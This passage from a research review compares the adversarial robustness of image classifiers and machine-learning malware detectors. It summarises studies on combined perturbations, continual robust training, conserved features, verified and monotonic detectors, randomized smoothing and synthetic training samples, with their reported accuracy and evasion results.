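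### Combined changes to one picture

Tramèr and Boneh also ran the kind of test that is missing for malware, in which an attacker combines two modifications without a larger total budget. For example, an attacker who uses 30% of the permitted noise can use at most 70% of the permitted rotation and shift.

Splitting a fixed budget between two kinds of noise should add little. Suppose one kind can lower a score by 7 points and the other by 6. If the effects are proportional to the budget and add up, half of each lowers the score by 6.5 points, less than the stronger kind alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for linear classifiers with noise limited by ℓp norms, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered a jointly trained classifier's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

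Rotation doesn't add values to pixels, so the argument fails for it. Combining rotation with ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Many combinations of program edits may be more like noise plus rotation than like two kinds of noise, since moving code changes where other edits can go. If so, detectors trained on several families of edits separately are more vulnerable to combinations of those families than the simple sum suggests.

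*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives the attacker more freedom. Its strongest attack changes hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, adds ℓ∞ noise, and searches for the most damaging order in which to apply these changes. Each change can go up to its own full limit, so the total allowed change grows with each one added. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the attack searching for the order in both cases.

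| Training | Unmodified | Five visual changes | Five visual changes and ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ samples | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Perceptual samples | 82.4% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Combined changes | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training on combinations helped a lot, although it used the same six changes as the test. Surprisingly, a classifier hardened against ℓ∞ noise did only half as well as one with no hardening (middle column). In malware detectors, too, longer IPR training raised the Kreuk attack's success rate. Hardening can therefore make a model more vulnerable to changes it was not trained on.

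### A broader definition of a small change

A defender could also replace the list of attacks with one broad perturbation set that contains most of them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* defines such a set by how different two pictures look. Since nobody can compute human judgement directly, it feeds both pictures into a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, φ:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

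In a test with human viewers, the distance computed with one such network correlated closely with how often people noticed a modification (0.94, where 1 is perfect). Warping, recolouring and noise that were about equally visible also had similar distances by this measure, so one limit can cover all three. Their ordinary pixel distances differed widely.

A classifier trained on the worst pictures within that perceptual limit withstood all five tested attacks on 32.5% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The next best method, training on ℓ2 samples, achieved 12.3%. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training achieved 27.8% and training directly on all four attacks achieved 21.4%. However, the perceptually trained classifier recognised only 71.6% of unmodified pictures, compared with 84.0% for the classifier trained on all four attacks.

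This is real progress on attacks absent from training, but an attack that searched the perceptual set thoroughly lowered the accuracy of the most resistant classifiers to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. The classifiers had learned to resist only familiar kinds of attack within the set. They did so badly in the later test with combined changes because it went beyond what this training had prepared them for.

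### Adding attacks over time

Most of these results date from 2019 to 2022. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found the same basic problem in newer experiments (*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, 2025). Their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on ℓ2 samples, withstood 69.7% of ℓ2 attacks but only 2.08% of StAdv attacks. A similar classifier, tested against twelve attacks, withstood all twelve on only 0.10% of pictures.

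Dai and colleagues don't expect a defender to anticipate every attack, so they train a classifier on the attacks known at the start and fine-tune it when a new one appears. Fine-tuning can make it less robust to the earlier attacks. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone raised accuracy against StAdv to 54.5% but lowered accuracy against ℓ2 to 45.45%. After further fine-tuning on ℓ∞ samples, accuracy against StAdv fell back to 11.17%. Hardened Android detectors lost robustness in much the same way when their monthly updates contained no attack samples.

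Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's raw class scores, h(x). It comes from a bound on the gap between the losses L₁ and L₂ under two attacks, where attack 1 can reach the pictures in C₁(x) and attack 2 those in C₂(x). With high probability,

$$L_1-L_2\le\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

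Here M measures how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and D shrinks as the number of pictures, n, grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, a classifier that resists one will also resist the other. But a defender who knows only attack 1 can directly reduce only that attack's term. The term for the unknown attack shrinks only if the smoothing also works against that attack, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

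The penalty also helped image classifiers to some extent. With it, the classifier trained on ℓ2 samples withstood 48.23% of StAdv attacks, up from 2.08% without it, while accuracy on unmodified pictures fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on StAdv then reduced its robustness to ℓ2 attacks by about 8 points instead of 24. Even the best variant withstood all twelve attacks on only 8.36% of pictures.

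That variant penalised the effect of random noise while training on ℓ∞ samples. Because the noise was used in addition to adversarial training, the result does not necessarily contradict the malware experiments, where random modifications were nearly useless for training. Adding the noise lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 51.0% to 40.6%. Dai and colleagues also found that random noise often did harm during later fine-tuning.

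### Where programs and pictures differ

Image studies usually limit the attacker to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within some distance of the original. One number sets the ball's size, and a larger ball contains every smaller one. A malware author instead has an open-ended list of possible program edits. The ball is mainly a convenience for researchers, and real attackers on image classifiers aren't confined to it either. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad-blocking software. Once researchers include changes such as fog, warping and rotation, the list of possible image edits is open-ended too.

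A more fundamental difference is how much an attacker can change. A modified picture normally has to look like the same thing to a person, which limits the attacker even when no mathematical limit is set. Malware has to run, but its bytes don't have to look the same to anyone, so an attacker can add megabytes of content. The perceptual method relies on a distance measure that tracks human judgement, and there is no similarly convenient measure for program behaviour.

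Attacks on images can also use gradients more directly than attacks on malware can, because PGD can adjust every pixel and still produce a valid image. Lucas and colleagues argue that image defences rely on explicit gradients and continuous inputs, and that these assumptions don't apply to malware. Their own attacks nevertheless use the gradient to choose among permitted edits. Generating a strong training sample therefore takes much longer for malware, so defenders are more tempted to train with a weak attack. Training with a weak attack can fail badly even for images, as catastrophic overfitting shows.

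A malware author usually wants only one mistake, a malicious file classed as benign, whereas most image tests count any wrong class as a success for the attacker. Malware detectors should therefore be easier to defend, since they need to resist attacks in only one direction. A detector can also take a shortcut and label anything with traces of an attack tool as malicious. An image classifier has no such shortcut, because a modified cat and a modified lorry still need different labels.

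The image results therefore need converting before they can be compared with malware evasion rates. The classifier trained on combined changes recognised 82.1% of unmodified pictures and 21.8% under the strongest attack. If only the pictures it recognised before the attack are counted, as in malware evasion, the attack success rate is about 73%, not the 78% found by counting all pictures.

The image results are harder to apply to false alarms in malware detection, because none of these studies reports accuracy at a fixed false alarm rate. An image classifier normally picks the class with the highest score, and researchers often accept a loss of eight or ten percentage points in accuracy on unmodified pictures. Under the 0.1% false alarm limit that Lucas and colleagues used, a malware detector that separates the classes slightly less well may miss much more malware. A method whose loss of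 accuracy seems acceptable on CIFAR-10 could therefore be useless in an antivirus product.

### A difference in kind or in degree?

The argument that malware detectors differ in kind from image classifiers rests on the lack of a limit on the attacker's changes and on the structure of the inputs. Bostani and colleagues also note that malware detectors range from linear models to deep networks, while image research relies largely on deep networks. Many image defences try to make a classifier's scores change slowly around each picture, but they found that, for Android features, robustness depended less on this smoothness than on whether training and attack changed the same features. If they are right, a penalty like the one Dai and colleagues use could smooth a detector's scores over the modifications used in training but do little to protect against changes to a feature that training never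 altered. If no distance measure describes what the attacker may do, choosing a better one cannot restore the lost protection.

Nearly every failure in the malware studies also appears in image classifiers. Protection is strongest against the attack used in training, transfers unevenly to other attacks, weakens when changes are combined, and fades when updates leave out earlier attacks. These failures occur even when gradients are exact, changes are small and training is fast, so difficulties specific to programs can't be the only cause.

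Results also vary a great deal within each domain. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD training protected fully against a realistic botnet attack but hardly at all against AIMED. These two computer security results differ more from each other than many image results differ from malware results. How closely the training samples resemble the later attack seems to matter more than whether the input is an image or a program.

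The evidence suggests that image classifiers and malware detectors share this failure to different degrees, but that one remedy for images has no equivalent for malware. Image researchers can at least try to define all the modified images that look the same to a person and train on those, but malware researchers have no comparable definition of all the modified programs that behave the same, in a form that a training attack can search. Image results are therefore a good warning about the attacks that narrow training fails to stop, but a poor guide to how much robustness a particular image defence would give a malware detector.

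### What a direct comparison would need

Of the experiments described so far, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing malware detectors and image classifiers under one protocol. They used both PGD and MalGuise on a detector that reads files as images, and they adapted their hardening method from DART, a defence that its developers had tested on ordinary image classification. But the study included no ordinary image task, so it can't show whether a photograph classifier hardened in the same way would have generalized better.

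A direct comparison would need an image task that resembles malware detection, such as finding forbidden pictures among harmless ones. The attacker would try only to make forbidden pictures pass as harmless, and the image classifier and the malware detector would have the same false alarm limit. Researchers would train each model on one family of changes at a time and test it against all the others, with equal numbers of training samples and equal search effort. Scores like those of Kang and colleagues, which compare each result with that of a model trained on the attack itself, would help correct for some attacks being stronger than others.

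The most informative experiment would remove the differences between the domains one at a time. The image attacker could be limited to a list of discrete edits, or allowed to add a border of any size around the picture, much as a malware author can append bytes to a file. If image classifiers' robustness became as narrow as malware detectors' only after the border was allowed, the lack of a size limit would be the likely cause. If it was that narrow before any of these changes, adversarial training would be the more likely cause.

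## Can a detector be made robust to modifications it was never trained on?

Malware researchers can't search through every program that behaves like a given sample, but they may not need to. Some changes would break the malware, so a defender can build a detector around what an attacker has to leave in place. Researchers support such designs with proofs and with tests on attacks held out of training. A proof covers every modification in a stated set, including ones nobody has tried, but none outside it. A test on a held-out attack can include modifications outside any such set, but it covers only the files that the attack produced.

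### PDF malware and the features it needs

PDFs can carry malware because they may contain scripts that run when someone opens the file. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened four detectors of malicious PDFs in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths a document contains, meaning the routes from its root to the objects inside it. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which reads metadata and content such as keyword counts. One version uses the actual values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

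One hardening method retrains the detector on variants generated by EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. EvadeML uses a genetic search to keep the most promising variants and a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. Tong and colleagues alternated between attacking and retraining for up to ten rounds, starting from 40 malicious files.

The alternative was to change the features directly, without building any PDFs. Here the training attack looks for a feature vector x that minimises

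$$f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=x_{M,i}\ \text{for all } i\in S$$

where f is the detector's score, x_M is the original malware, and λ sets the price of changing it. S contains the conserved features, those that an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malware. An automated procedure found eight of them among SL2013's 6,087 features, including a path to a script that runs when the document opens. Conserved features don't have to be good signs of malice, since benign documents also have pages and scripts. Their purpose is to keep the training attack from producing samples that couldn't work.

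The table shows robust accuracy against EvadeML on 100 malicious files.

| Detector | No hardening | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, actual values | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Tong and colleagues then tried five other attacks, some of which evaded detectors trained on EvadeML, the training a defender would probably have chosen from the earlier results. MalGAN, which only adds features, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time but never evaded the ones trained with conserved features. An improved mimicry attack, which makes a malicious PDF resemble the most benign-looking documents available, largely defeated the EvadeML-trained PDFRate that uses actual values,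 but feature-space training stopped it.

EvadeML can insert, delete and swap objects, so it is surprising that training on its variants failed to protect against an attack that only inserts. The variants probably covered too narrow a range of changes, since EvadeML made them from 40 files using objects from a few benign documents, whereas the feature-space attack could change almost any feature.

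Another attack hid the conserved features by writing certain names in the file in an alternative notation that PDF readers can parse but PDFRate's feature extractor could not. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of the modified files. The detector that Tong and colleagues had trained on all features, while holding the conserved ones fixed, caught 98%, evidently because it also used other features.

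The method did less well against reverse mimicry, which puts a malicious script into a benign document. Some of these scripts sat on paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, and a detector can't learn to use a feature it never receives. The method also assumes that the defender has found what the malware needs. An attacker who finds another way to trigger the same exploit could do without a conserved feature. The choice of features already mattered in these tests. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript features that an expert would pick, Hidost's robust accuracy against EvadeML was 53% instead of 100%.

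Training Hidost with conserved features reduced ordinary detection only slightly overall. Its AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, was about 99.8%. But at very low false alarm rates, where losses matter most, it caught less malware than the EvadeML-trained version.

### Proving robustness to simple edits

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, started with the small edits that make up larger attacks. A PDF is a tree whose main branches hold things such as pages, metadata and actions. Chen and colleagues count any change within a single main branch as distance one, however large the change is. Insertions under the pages branch can switch on up to 1,195 features, so they alone allow 2¹¹⁹⁵ different feature vectors.

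No attack can try every possible modification, but a defender can calculate limits on the detector's score. Suppose a malicious file scores 4, and an attacker may add two features that lower the score by 1.5 and 2. The lowest possible score is 0.5, so if the alarm threshold is 0, the detector catches every version without anyone having to test each one. Chen and colleagues do this for a neural network by passing a range of values through each layer instead of a single value. The resulting range includes every score the modified versions can get, but it may also include scores that none of them can get. If the lower end of the range stays above the threshold, the detector catches every version. Otherwise, an evasive version may or may not exist.

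They also use this range calculation to train the detector. Unlike an attack, it gives a loss no smaller than the true maximum, so reducing that loss also limits the worst case. This check applies to the finished detector, whereas PAD's theorem concerned the search during training.

The next table shows the share of about 3,400 malicious test files for which the check succeeded. The "verified" detectors were trained on the range calculation.

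| Detector | False alarms | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No hardening | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, one-branch edits | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Verified, one-branch edits | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified, one-branch edits and unlimited insertion | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

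Attacks can fail even against a detector that scores zero on the check. The check could not guarantee the adversarially trained detector's robustness on any file, yet a gradient attack limited to insertions in one branch failed on 84.6% of files. Both verified detectors also withstood more deletions in two branches than the unhardened detector did, although Chen and colleagues had trained neither on such deletions.

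Chen and colleagues then removed the limits. A stronger version of EvadeML, which again checked its files in a sandbox, eventually got every file past the detector verified for one-branch edits. But it had to change at least 159 features to get even one file past that detector, compared with 49 for the unhardened one. An adaptive attack they designed to spread its edits over many branches needed at least 263 feature changes. The detector also verified for unlimited insertion still caught 44% of files after three weeks of adaptive attack, although the search had stalled and a better one might have evaded it with more files.

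The training therefore made evasion harder, but still possible, with modifications it did not cover. How much harder is uncertain, because a single edit can change many features, as Pierazzi and colleagues found with transplanted Android code. Chen and colleagues' guarantees apply to edits that start from a known malicious PDF, while reverse mimicry starts from a benign one. Reverse mimicry completely bypassed the protection for one-branch edits, but the detector verified for unlimited insertion caught 50.8% of these files.

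The main drawback is more false alarms. The false alarm rate rose eightfold with the one-branch guarantees and to almost 2% with unlimited insertion. Both results come from a fairly small collection of PDFs that ordinary detectors classify almost perfectly.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A defender can get protection against unlimited insertion more directly, from the form of the model. A detector is monotonic if increasing any feature can never lower its score. The simplest example is a linear model with no negative weights. If an attacker only adds features, turning x into x′, then every x′ᵢ is at least as large as xᵢ, and

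$$s(x')-s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,(x'_i-x_i)\ge 0$$

because no term in the sum is negative. A file that was above the alarm threshold therefore stays above it. The same holds for a neural network if no weight in any layer is negative and its activation functions never decrease, since each layer then passes on values at least as large as before.

The proof holds for any search strategy, any number of additions and any level of attacker knowledge of the model. It also covers combinations of additions, for which most hardened detectors have no guarantee.

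The drawback of requiring non-negative weights is that benign features can no longer count in a file's favour. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reported much greater robustness with a limited loss of accuracy. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) began with fully constrained networks and then relaxed the constraints to recover accuracy, which gives up the general proof. The loss of accuracy can be large. Chen and colleagues cite a monotonic detector by Incer and colleagues that detected only 62% of later malware in a collection of over 1.1 million Windows programs, after the constraint lowered its detection rate by 13%.

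Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this cost for Android malware. Their detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the names of its permissions and system calls. A general-purpose text encoder converts each string to numbers, and a small network turns those into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value found in any string. If S is the app's original set of strings and o is what the attacker adds, the result r satisfies

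$$r(S\cup o)=\max\{r(S),\,r(o)\}\ge r(S)$$

in every position. A final layer without negative weights turns r into the score, so additions can't lower it. The earlier network can have negative weights, because it processes each string separately and an added string doesn't affect the values for the others.

Herzog and colleagues tested it on 30 months of new apps, updating every detector each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker could transplant up to 100 pieces of benign code into each malicious app. The table shows results for the greedy attack APG when the monthly updates also included the modified malware.

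| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 55.4% |
| DeepDrebin without negative weights | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotonic final layer | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |

The constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by almost ten points without an attack and raised it by less than two under this attack. It raised F1 by about eight points when the attacker pushed each app further towards a benign verdict so that analysts would be less likely to select it for labelling. Whether the constraint is worth using therefore depends on how much of the malware has been modified in this way.

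MalSets has a clearer advantage when attackers obtain new code. The detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened lost most of their protection when attackers used new gadgets. MalSets needs no list of gadgets, because its guarantee also covers strings that appeared after training. Its monotonic constraint also causes fewer problems when the detector reads every string. A monotonic detector has to score a benign app at least as high as a malicious one if the benign app contains all the malicious app's visible features. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it could read every string.

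The zeros in the last column add little to the proof, because the attacks in this test could only add features. Herzog and colleagues exclude the removal of malicious features from their threat model. If a detector gives one system call a weight of 3 and an equivalent call a weight of 1, replacing the first with the second lowers the score by 2, and the proof no longer applies. Encrypting a string or renaming a component can have the same effect.

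In Chen and colleagues' tests on PDFs, monotonic decision trees withstood unlimited insertion on 99% of files, but verification could guarantee at most 8.8% of files against deletion in one branch of the document. An adaptive attack then moved the exploit to another place in the document where it could still run, and deleted what was left at the original location. With ten or fewer feature changes per file, the attack evaded one of these detectors on every file.

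### Fitting the features to the attacker's changes

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, offer a way to include some substitutions. They begin with the programs themselves and a list M of permitted transformations. They write

$$P\preceq_M P'$$

if some sequence of transformations in M turns program P into P′. This relation is a preorder. Every program is related to itself, and if P leads to P′ and P′ leads to P″, then P leads to P″. Two programs may also be unrelated, or each may lead to the other. A detector is robust for M if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ that the attacker can reach from P.

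A monotonic model guarantees robustness only if no permitted modification can lower the value of any feature. The number of sections in a file may meet this condition, but the proportion of a particular byte doesn't, because adding other bytes lowers it. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features that are difficult to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of imported functions. The guarantee therefore assumes that the attacker has only the compiled program, and it may not hold against a malware author who can rewrite the source.

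They also prove a kind of converse, that every detector that is robust for M can be split into a step that processes the features and a monotonic classifier. But this split can be trivial. Permitted transformations can't change such a detector's verdict from malicious to benign, so the processing step could simply output that verdict. The theorem shows that a suitable representation exists if a robust detector does, but not how to find one that also lets the classifier detect malware well.

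ERDALT, their practical method, tries to learn such a representation from examples. Suppose an attacker can replace one file-opening function with an equivalent one. The count for the old function falls by one and the count for the new one rises by one, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT has a linear layer L that can learn to use the sum, followed by a monotonic network. If δ₁ to δₙ are the changes in the features caused by n successive transformations, then

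$$L(\phi(P'))-L(\phi(P))=\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(\delta_j)\ge 0$$

provided that L(δ) has no negative entry for any single transformation. Here φ converts a program to its features. Under this condition, robustness to each transformation separately also gives robustness to every combination of them, which training on separate attacks does not.

The condition requires the defender to know every possible δ during training, and the number of them to be finite. A new substitution could lower one of the learned sums. In practice, training penalises negative values of L(δ) but does not rule them out, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

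They trained the protected detectors with 1,033 modified programs and attacked 200 malicious Windows files in eight ways, for up to 60 seconds per attack. In the table, a file counts as caught only if all eight attacks failed. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | The 40 selected features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
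| Monotonic decision trees | The 40 selected features | 76.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Adversarially trained random forest | EMBER | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that the known attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotonic network without the linear layer did worse than an ordinary network, which had a robust accuracy of 82%. Constraining a model to be monotonic helps little when the attacker can lower its inputs. ERDALT corrected most of this weakness, but adversarial training of a random forest achieved similar robustness and a better AUC. ERDALT should have an advantage on new combinations of known transformations, but Gimenez and colleagues report no test of this, and none on a type of attack held out of training.

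### Voting on randomly thinned copies

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that a detector's verdict will stay the same if an attacker changes only a limited amount of a file. *RS-Del* (2023) applies it to executables by making many copies of a file, deleting random bytes from each, classifying the copies and combining the verdicts. The copies don't have to run. If an attacker has inserted only a few bytes, many copies will contain none of them, and the detector will classify those copies as it would copies of the original file.

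A simple case shows both the strength of this argument and its limit. Suppose that each byte has a 0.3% chance of surviving in a copy, and that the detector flags 95% of the copies of the original malware. After an attacker inserts k bytes, the share of copies flagged is at least

$$0.95\times 0.997^{k}$$

This is about 65% for 128 bytes, so a majority still flags the file whatever the bytes are and wherever they are placed. It falls to about 5% for 1,000 bytes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

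*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that deletion smoothing achieved a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. The certification covers insertion, deletion and substitution, so it allows for removal, which a monotonic detector does not. But the same paper lists Disp among the attacks that can exceed the certified size and evade the detector. With a growth limit of 1%, Disp can add about 10,000 bytes to a one-megabyte file. Gimenez and colleagues say that smoothing also lowers accuracy significantly.

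Other versions of smoothing divide a file into chunks or work on extracted features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses features of Windows programs, removing groups of them and adding noise to obtain guarantees against malware that rewrites its own code. A limit on changed features may suit some program modifications better than a limit on changed bytes, but the guarantee would still not cover a modification that changes more features than the limit allows.

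### Averaging several hardened networks

Doan, Yang and colleagues, in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, give a different argument for robustness beyond the training attack. Every working modified program has a feature vector. If the feature changes permitted in training can produce all of those vectors, a detector that withstands every permitted change also withstands every real attack, including unknown ones.

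The reasoning is sound, but both of its conditions are hard to meet. The limit has to be wide enough to include real modifications, and the detector has to be robust to every modification within it. Doan and colleagues trained with PGD on Windows features and then raised the attack's limit. They used a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its parameters. In practice, they trained several copies of a network together, penalised them for being too similar, and averaged their predictions, so an attacker has to fool the average rather than a single network.

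The table shows the share of malware detected on SOREL-20M, a collection of about 20 million Windows samples.

| PGD limit | One hardened network | Hardened Bayesian network |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| 0.03 | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| 0.05 | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.2 | 17.3% | 25.4% |
| 0.3 | 13.3% | 23.1% |

Averaging didn't reduce ordinary detection compared with a single hardened network, and it helped most at a limit of 0.1. But detection fell to 23% at the highest limit, so the argument can't guarantee robustness to modifications that move the features that far.

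Doan and colleagues also tested real modified malware. One set contained 7,137 files with 100,000 identical bytes added to each, and another contained 1,001 files that other researchers had made with a greedy attack. The hardened Bayesian network caught 99.9% of both sets. A single hardened network caught 92.6% and 91.8%, and a single unhardened one caught 69.5% and 74.9%. So training on feature changes helped against real modifications that it had not included. However, these tests were closer to a replay test than to an adaptive attack, because the identical bytes were not optimised against any detector and the greedy attack had not targeted the hardened network.

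In a further test with FGSM, the Bayesian network still caught 92.2% of malware at the highest limit. It caught only 30.8% in the same comparison against PGD, the stronger search, so the FGSM result is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

### Training on malware that does not exist

Phantomware, the method by Rullo, tries to anticipate new variants of a malware family from as few as one known sample. It works with the 128 numbers that MalConv calculates for a file just before its final decision. Phantomware selects benign files that lie close to the malware family or at the edges of the benign group, then moves their representations towards the family:

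$$\tilde m=g+\alpha\Delta$$

Here g represents a benign file, and Δ points from the benign files towards the malware, giving most weight to the numbers that best separate the two. The distance α is random, between 0.1 and 1. Rullo labels the resulting points as malicious and retrains only MalConv's last layer.

To imitate the start of a malware campaign, Rullo gave MalConv five samples from each family and tested it on the ten newest. The original detector missed at least one new sample in 23 of 57 families. Adding 50 synthetic points for each of these 23 families raised detection across all 57 from 510 to 558 of 570 samples. The test samples were real variants, not optimised to evade the detector, so the result is more about how malware naturally develops than about deliberate evasion.

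False alarms rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. Some increase is expected because Phantomware deliberately places malicious training points near benign files, but few antivirus users would accept one this large. Simply lowering the alarm threshold might have achieved part of the improvement.

Retraining the last layer also can't restore information that the earlier layers have discarded. If a new modification gives malware almost the same 128 numbers as a benign file, Phantomware can't flag the malware without flagging the benign file too. Phantomware's gains also didn't depend entirely on knowing the malware's family. When Rullo replaced Δ with a direction from an unrelated family, detection was at least as good for nine of the 23 families. For those nine, a general shift towards flagging more files may explain much of the benefit.
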